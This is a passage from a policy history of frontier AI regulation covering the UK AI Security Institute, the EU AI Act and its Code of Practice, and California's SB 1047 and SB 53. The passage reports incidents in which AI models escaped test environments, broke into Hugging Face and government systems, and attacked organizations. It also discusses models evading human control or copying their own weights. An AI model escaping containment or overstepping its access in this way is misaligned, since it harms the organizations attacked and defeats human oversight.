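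The institute's tests changed less than its name. The companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023 and the first joint tests had already covered weapons and cyberattacks. The institute mainly dropped the launch announcement's language about bias and fairness. Loss of control stayed on the agenda. In October 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords that the institute still studied "risks from autonomous systems", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a record of parliamentary answers.

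By late 2026 ministers were again saying in public what Sunak had said in 2023. On 12 October they promised to prepare for AI systems that evade human oversight, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). On 30 November Burnham called for countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", citing recent progress in AI and a rise in cyberattacks. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

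### The frontier AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, mentioned such a law but listed no bill. Kyle told technology companies that the bill would focus on large language models and make the institute more independent of ministers, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

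The Tony Blair Institute recommended a narrow bill on frontier AI safety in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. The bill would leave thresholds, tests and reporting formats to technical bodies, which could change them without a new act of Parliament. The AI Safety Institute would become independent but would have no power to regulate, because these powers would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

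The government never introduced the bill. In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers would give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*). This was essentially the policy of the 2023 white paper. "Frontier AI Regulation" had argued that this kind of use-by-use regulation was insufficient for frontier models.

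In a parliamentary debate in December 2025, one MP asked for a stronger legal remit for the institute and called the absence of a bill "profoundly disappointing" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). In June 2026 a peer suggested that a committee of both Houses examine proposals for one (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called existing law "patchy and confused", though its examples were deepfakes, profiling of prisoners and facial recognition. It wanted developers to bear more responsibility for such harms. In a letter to MPs, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

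The most detailed demand came on 18 November 2026, when MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Among them, the government had no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt a release. The longtermist-funded groups had asked for similar measures on several of these points in 2023. But the MPs argued that people needed to trust AI before they would adopt it, and cited recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and entered government systems.

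Ministers have moved furthest on incident reporting. In October 2026 they said they would consider how operators of essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Reports from these operators would be a much less direct way to learn about a dangerous model than requiring the company that built it to report.

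### The dispute over voluntary access

Critics of the institute's voluntary arrangements have said since 2024 that a developer can decline to take part. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee was concerned that year by reports that the institute could not get some companies' models before release. Wired-Gov reported that the committee's chair, Greg Clark, said companies had agreed at Bletchley to submit their new models. It also reported that the committee wanted the next government to name those that did not. Naming a company would put pressure on it if it cared about its reputation, but would not give the institute its models to test.

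Two years later, access also depended on the American government. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the argument in its headline material as "Because they’re American companies". The White House wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

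The Trump administration soon withdrew the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and access resumed after 17 days. The next day the British government said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. Leading companies were releasing new models every few weeks by then, so even a short interruption could make the institute miss a release.

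The usual reply is that companies share more with a body they trust than with one that can punish them. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) points out that the institute was the only organization outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Cavanaugh was a fellow at GovAI, so this defence comes partly from a longtermist-funded group, although several such groups had wanted compulsory testing in 2023. Mythos is good evidence that a trusted body can get access that no British law requires. By November, however, Cavanaugh and Camilleri were writing that the institute could no longer count on its privileged access. They suggested that it do more work that doesn't require such access, such as helping British testing companies grow.

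A law would solve only part of the problem. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond Britain's reach, as the committee of MPs acknowledged. Parliament could forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but the company might then release it elsewhere first, and the institute would see it later than it does now. A British law also could not easily override an American order to withhold a model. But while the institute relies on trust, it has no way to act when it thinks a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees. A power to stop sales in Britain would at least cover that case, and the government could give it to a separate regulator to limit the harm to the institute's relations with companies.

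Critics have become more suspicious of the arrangement because of the companies' links with the people who designed it. Sunak became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, and ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the body that then vetted former ministers' jobs, set out the risks of the appointment. Clifford later joined the company, and openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s sovereign AI* treated the move as a sign of how dependent British technology policy had become on Silicon Valley. Both jobs came after the decisions of 2023, so they do not show that Anthropic influenced those decisions.

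Prime Minister Burnham's proposals of 30 November 2026 kept the voluntary approach. He wanted countries to agree on four guardrails during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Under the proposals, independent experts might work inside the companies. In the meantime, he asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing.

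## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, 2021 to 2026

The European Union has binding rules for developers of the most capable AI models, something Britain promised but never introduced. These rules were a late addition to the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, of 21 April 2021, regulated AI systems according to their intended use and did not mention general-purpose models. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and classed others as high-risk, including screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. Developers of high-risk systems would have to manage the risks and show that the systems met EU requirements before selling them.

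GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, did not fit this scheme because it had no single intended use. The same model could write advertisements or screen job applicants. A company that turned it into a recruitment tool would have had to comply with the high-risk rules, even though only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve an EU law. Each adopts its own version of the Commission's draft, and they then negotiate a final text in meetings called trilogues. The AI Act's treatment of general-purpose models changed at every stage.

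### From an exemption to a set of duties

Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2021, added the first provision on "general purpose AI systems", Article 52a, mostly to exempt them. Selling such a system would not by itself bring the developer under the law, and anyone who adapted it for a high-risk use would take on the legal duties.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the reverse. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, published in May 2022, proposed wording for a definition and three new articles. Developers would have to meet the high-risk requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the others as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse and register their systems. Before a system went on sale, a "notified body", an independent organization that a government authorizes to check products, would have to assess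 it.

FLI's examples of harm resembled the concerns of civil rights groups. GPT-3 had shown bias against Muslims, some systems had revealed personal data, and a chatbot based on GPT-3 had told someone to commit suicide. FLI also argued that small European companies would otherwise have to answer for flaws in American models that they could not inspect. It credited this argument to ALLAI, an organization that promotes responsible AI. By 2022, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already suggested a version of FLI's definition.

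The governments supported limited rules for general-purpose systems. In May 2022 the French presidency proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position left the Commission to decide the details later and let developers assess their own systems. It also exempted any developer whose instructions ruled out all high-risk uses, unless the developer had reason to expect misuse.

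### Who else wanted the models covered

ChatGPT made the gap in the law obvious to people outside AI policy. On 14 June 2023 Parliament voted by 499 to 28 for a version with separate duties for "foundation models". Their developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and involve independent experts in doing so.

Several groups outside the longtermist network had asked for something similar. In an April 2023 brief signed by more than 50 experts and institutions, AI Now urged the EU not to exclude general-purpose AI from the AI Act and argued that developers should not be able to escape their duties with a standard legal disclaimer. FLI criticized the same loophole that July. The Mozilla Foundation had argued in 2022 that developers of general-purpose systems should share responsibility with the companies that adapt them.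 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organizations, campaigned mainly against biometric surveillance but also opposed letting companies opt out of the law.

These groups were worried about discrimination, surveillance and the power of large companies, and AI Now was openly sceptical of warnings about extinction. Because they also supported covering general-purpose models, it is hard to credit FLI with that decision. FLI's contribution is easier to see in the details of the rules, because it had been supplying draft articles since before ChatGPT's release, when few politicians were interested.

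The Future Society, a policy organization in the longtermist network, focused on how to group the models. In September 2023 it proposed tiers, with the strictest duties for the few most capable models. The final law also has tiers, but the Spanish presidency was working on a tiered system by October, and the available evidence does not show whether it took the idea from The Future Society.

### Company lobbying and the revolt of three governments

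OpenAI had lobbied against broad coverage. According to documents Time published in June 2023, it told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the burden should fall mainly on the companies that put such systems to high-risk uses. In May 2023, the same month he asked the US Senate for a licensing regime, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the law, but he withdrew the remark within days.

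Companies also had more access than their critics. Industry took part in 84 of the 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels.

The most serious threat to the rules came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, at first without penalties. They argued that the risks lay in how people used AI and not in the technology itself, which was the logic of the 2021 draft. France and Germany each had a national company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both companies opposed strict rules for foundation models. Mistral's advisers included the former French digital minister Cédric O.

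Parliament refused to accept self-regulation, and the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. The three governments had failed to keep binding duties for developers out of the law, but they had influenced how companies would meet them. Developers could show compliance by following a code of practice that industry would help to write. Open-source models would be exempt from some of the paperwork unless they posed systemic risk, which suited Mistral.

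### What FLI asked for and what it got

In July 2023, FLI set out its requests for the trilogues in *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023). It kept the demand for a notified body and added several others, including "know your customer" checks. A developer would have to find out what its business customers planned to do with a model, check regularly that they were keeping to those plans, and cut off access if necessary. The table compares FLI's requests with the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

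| FLI's request | Year | What the Act contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put duties on all developers of general-purpose AI | 2022, 2023 | Basic duties for all general-purpose models (Article 53), with more for those that pose systemic risk (Article 55) | Adopted, with tiers |
| Give companies that build on a model the information they need | 2022 | A duty to provide it, with an exception for many open-source models (Article 53) | Largely adopted |
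| Assess foreseeable misuse and new risks | 2022 | Required only for models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Partly adopted |
| Have a notified body assess each system before sale | 2022, 2023 | Developers evaluate their own models (Article 55) | Rejected |
| Check what customers do with the model | 2023 | No such duty | Rejected |
| Remove the exemption for developers who rule out high-risk uses | 2023 | Such a statement does not remove a model developer's duties under Articles 53 and 55 | Adopted |
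| Create an independent AI Office | 2023 | An AI Office, but inside the Commission | Partly adopted |
| Tell regulators about planned releases | 2023 | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk test, or of knowing that a model will meet it (Article 52) | Partly adopted |
| Give approved researchers access to models | 2023 | No general right of access | Rejected |

The Act left out the two FLI requests that would have given outsiders the most control. The more important was certification by a notified body. Brakel and Uuk wanted accredited auditors to "sign off on mandatory certification" before release, much as in FLI's April 2023 policy paper, but the Act contains nothing like this licence for general-purpose models. The Act also left out customer checks, although Brakel and Uuk pointed out that Microsoft had proposed a version of them and OpenAI favoured them.

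Some of the successes are weak evidence of influence. Parliament had already proposed an AI Office when FLI endorsed the idea, and AI Now had attacked the exemption before FLI did. The tiers went against FLI's stated preference. Brakel and Uuk supported the Council's approach of treating all general-purpose systems alike because they feared that a separate class with heavier duties would encourage developers to avoid being placed in it.

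### The threshold of 10^25

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It is unclear who first proposed this number, which entered the negotiations in the last weeks of 2023. Neither of FLI's papers contains a compute threshold. Longtermist-funded groups proposed 10^26 that year. Jason Matheny of RAND recommended that figure to Congress, and the US executive order adopted it. If the EU had copied those proposals, it would probably have chosen 10^26.

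The Commission's explanation was simpler. In December 2023 it said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The EU's threshold fell between two generations of models and covered a product already on sale, while the American threshold, which was ten times higher, covered only future models.

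A model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that looks dangerous. The Act counts compute more broadly than the US order did, since a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) includes the generation of synthetic training data. This partly covers models that learn from the answers of stronger ones, although companies have complained that they cannot isolate the compute used to generate such data.

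The Commission later added two more figures in its guidelines. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* gives the one for deciding what counts as a general-purpose model at all: more than 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language. A model with 10 billion parameters would pass it after about 1.7 trillion training tokens. The other applies to companies that modify someone else's model. They take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model of exactly 10^25 FLOP, that is:

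10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Very few companies that adapt models spend so much, so most of the duties stay with the original developer, as FLI had wanted.

The research centre CERRE (2025) warned that the fixed threshold might quickly become a poor proxy for risk. By April 2026, experts and several governments had urged the Commission to update it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed it within months. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law but had not committed to doing so.

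Longtermist-funded experts are easier to find in this later debate than in the choice of the original number. In 2025 the Commission's science service published *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study of the question by Erben, Negele and colleagues. Lennart Heim, one of the four researchers, had defended such thresholds while at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

### What developers must do

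All developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These duties apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are established (Article 2, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026).

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Developers must:

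- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from developing, selling or using the model
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks and theft

The second duty goes beyond the reporting the US order required, but the developer does not need the Commission's approval before release. If the Commission thinks the precautions are inadequate, it has to investigate and order changes, usually after people have started using the model.

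A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition covers unlawful discrimination, which few of the 2023 proposals did. But it requires actual harm, so a model that tries to copy itself to another computer and fails would not count. Shevlane and colleagues had wanted developers to report alarming test results too.

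### Rights, product safety and catastrophe

The Act combines justifications based on product safety, fundamental rights and systemic risk. Its legal form comes from product safety. The EU adopted it under the treaty article on the internal market, which it also uses for laws on toys and lifts, and high-risk systems carry the same CE mark as those products. Its stated aims include protecting fundamental rights, which the 2021 draft already emphasized. The EU added systemic risk later, with the rules for general-purpose models.

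The term "systemic risk" came from the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires very large online platforms to assess such risks to elections, public health and rights. Brakel and Uuk of FLI cited that law when they asked for the AI Act to cover risks to "society as a whole", and the final definition of systemic risk contains the same phrase. The shared wording does not by itself show that FLI influenced the definition, because the negotiators could have drawn on the same law.

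The recital that gives examples of systemic risk is much closer to longtermist concerns. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and models that make copies of themselves. It also lists bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. The recital cites "international approaches" as the source of the list, most of which appears almost word for word in a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in October 2023. That code resembles the voluntary commitments that seven companies had made to the White House in July. The ideas of the dangerous-capabilities researchers reached European law through companies and diplomats who had already adopted them.

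FLI's 2022 paper was about rights, safety and fairness to small businesses. Its 2023 paper added weapons and "technical alignment failures", and compared AI with commercial aviation, where heavy regulation had coincided with fewer deaths and growing traffic. Neither paper used extinction or future generations as an argument. FLI had called for a pause on training more powerful models four months before the 2023 paper, so it was choosing reasons to suit lawmakers who were writing a product safety law.

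### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves most of the detail on how to evaluate a model and how much risk is too much to a code of practice. Longtermist-funded experts had a much clearer role in writing that code. The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote three drafts and the final version, with comments from more than a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups.

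Yoshua Bengio, who had signed FLI's pause letter, chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, first author of "Frontier AI Regulation", was a vice-chair of the group on governance. Others had no such connection, including Marietje Schaake, who chaired the governance group. She was a former member of the European Parliament known for her work on digital rights and the power of technology companies.

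The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to work through these steps:

1. Write a framework that explains how it will assess and control systemic risks, and define in advance the levels of risk it will not accept.
2. Examine four risks for every model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks.
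3. Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be.
4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.
5. Give the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of its release.
6. Keep monitoring the model afterwards and report serious incidents.

Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. This requirement restores some of what FLI lost in 2023, but the company chooses the evaluators, and they cannot prevent a release.

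The chapter contains all four minimum standards in "Frontier AI Regulation", from testing for dangerous capabilities to monitoring after release. Since Anderljung worked on both documents, the overlap is among the best evidence that a longtermist-funded group shaped a European rule. It is not conclusive, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks by 2024, and the drafters were supposed to build on existing practice.

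The Code also turns the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to another system | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

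Civil rights groups complained during the drafting that the list of four risks made discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights secondary. The complaint had merit, because a signatory must always test for weapons and loss of control but examines threats to rights only if its own search identifies them as systemic. The Act gave rights and catastrophes roughly equal prominence, while the Code gave more to catastrophes.

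In mid-2025, companies asked for a higher compute threshold and more time to implement the Code. A week before the Code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act. The Commission kept to its schedule, and the duties for new models began on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

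Most of the leading developers signed the Code anyway, including Mistral. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the other signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. The Commission said these companies could expect more scrutiny (Euronews, 2025).

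### What the simplification law changed

In 2026 the EU amended the Act to make it easier to apply. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

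The duties in Articles 53 and 55 and the threshold stayed in place. The 2021 draft had regulated high-risk uses and did not cover general-purpose models, but by August 2026 the rules for general-purpose models were in force and the rules for high-risk uses were not. The politics were less favourable to regulation than this result suggests. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the liberal Renew group and three groups to the right of the centre thought the changes did not go far enough, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail".

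The amendments affected general-purpose models in smaller ways. The original Act let the Commission approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU, but the amended Article 56 omits this power. The AI Office also gained more control over AI systems, such as chatbots, when the same corporate group makes both the system and the model behind it. The regulation's recitals show that the accompanying powers to investigate and fine concern AI systems, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, describes them as new powers over model developers. The Commission's powers over the models were already in the 2024 Act, with a starting date of 2 August 2026.

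### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and order a developer to correct a fault, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary. It can even require a company to withdraw a model from the market, as 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, told Chinese readers. The British institute has none of these powers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure above a turnover of:

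€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) again lists threats to fundamental rights, along with the Code's four risks, among the dangers that developers must address.

The AI Office is small for the job. It had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission asked for 38 more, an increase of about a quarter, but the new posts depend on the 2027 budget. The simplification law promises the office "adequate resources" but does not specify an amount. By October the Commission was facing criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which FLI publishes.

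A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, previously led The Future Society. As in Britain, it is easier to find the network's people in the institutions that carry out the policy than to trace their part in the decision to adopt it.

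The first test of the Act's rules for general-purpose models came in July 2026, before the EU's enforcement powers took effect. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. OpenAI did notify the EU of the hack under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

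The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August. Developers whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it became public that the office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient (relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In November the Commission requested further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

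Several groups pressed for tougher action. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organize a letter to the Commission before the powers began, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". In November The Future Society and two other organizations, with support from two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to use every available measure, up to fines and removal from the market. The three organizations also wanted the EU to be able to check what developers report about their compute and tests, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations.

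Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that people dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had presented the case as the first test of the rules. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that come from developing a model, and a test that breaks into other companies' computers looks like a failure to do that. This argument for coverage is stronger for a model that was already on sale when the test took place than for an unreleased one.

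Anderljung and colleagues had warned in 2023 that requiring a licence only for release would miss a dangerous model that a company used only internally. The EU based its duties on the sale of a product, which left it unclear how the law applied before release.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

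## State laws and incident reporting, 2024 to 2026

When licensing stalled in Congress, supporters of frontier AI rules turned to the states, especially California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, usually called SB 1047. It combined several proposals that policy groups had published in 2023.

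### SB 1047 and its sponsors

In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organizations that help draft it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy had given the Center about $12.5 million, with the last grant coming four months before the bill was introduced. The other two sponsors came to the bill from different concerns. Encode Justice was a youth group that began by opposing the use of algorithms in bail decisions, and Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic issues such as guaranteed income.

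The final version of SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Inside Global Tech noted that the bill drew on concepts from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had the same compute threshold. An early version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the threshold. This would have included efficient models trained with less compute, but developers might not have known in advance whether the law applied to them.

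Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely, according to the California Legislature's bill text. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to AGORA's summary, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Companies that sold large amounts of computing power had to check who their customers were.

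This was not licensing, because nobody needed the state's permission to release a model. But if a violation caused serious harm, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training. For a model whose compute cost $100 million, that is:

0.10 × $100 million = $10 million

Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, 15 months after Sam Altman had asked the Senate for licensing. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would hurt academic research and open-source developers, who cannot control what others do with their models. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August the legislature made many of them, including a limit on the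 attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in a high-risk setting, and argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the next bill, he agreed that the problem was urgent but wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could change with the technology.

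Newsom's criticism of the threshold was reasonable, but it probably does not explain his veto. The law he signed a year later also uses 10^26 operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with large revenues, so it focuses even more on the biggest developers. It differs from the vetoed bill much more in what it requires of those developers.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Its June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener based SB 53 on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

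| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Written before training | Published framework, reviewed every year |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
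| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Not prohibited |
| Outside audits | Every year | The company only explains how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Checks on buyers of computing power | Required | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Main penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, for violations that cause harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

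The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

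A large developer's framework must explain how the developer identifies and reduces such risks, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using models internally. The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, so the act covers some models that are never released.

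Under California's SB 53, a company decides how cautious its framework should be. The state can penalize the company for failing to publish the framework, violating it or making false statements about it, but not for having a weak one. If a company follows its framework and its model still causes a disaster, SB 53 imposes no penalty for the harm, although victims may still sue under other laws.

The whistleblower rules are stricter. Developers may not retaliate against employees who tell managers or the authorities about a violation of the act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so most other engineers must rely on California's general whistleblower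 law.

### Who supported SB 53, and why

Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53. The third sponsor was the Secure AI Project, a new group co-founded by Nick Beckstead, who had led the FTX Future Fund. People from the network of longtermist donors were therefore still close to the drafting, though its money had no demonstrable role.

The California Senate Rules Committee lists nearly 50 supporters of the bill, including the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, but also the California Federation of Labor Unions, the children's media group Common Sense Media and the University of California. Anthropic also endorsed the bill. With such a broad coalition, it is difficult to credit the law to one group of donors, and the governor's working group had already made the main recommendations.

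Supporters relied heavily on the working group's report, including its principle of "trust but verify". They argued that the bill required large companies to do little more than they had already voluntarily promised. The act's findings mention public trust, competition and catastrophic risks, including "loss of control", but not extinction or future generations. The title also changed, from "Safe and Secure Innovation" to "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence".

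The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, replied that evasion of human control was too abstract a risk to regulate and that detailed safety plans would burden start-ups. The second objection is weak against the final text, since start-ups below the revenue threshold do not have to write a framework. The first is more serious, because companies and officials may disagree about when a model has evaded control.

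The Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025. The Assembly then added requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports, and passed the amended bill by 45 to 7 that September. Removing liability for harm and the ban on unreasonable releases probably made the bill much easier to pass, and more acceptable to a governor who had vetoed a bill containing both.

### New York's RAISE Act

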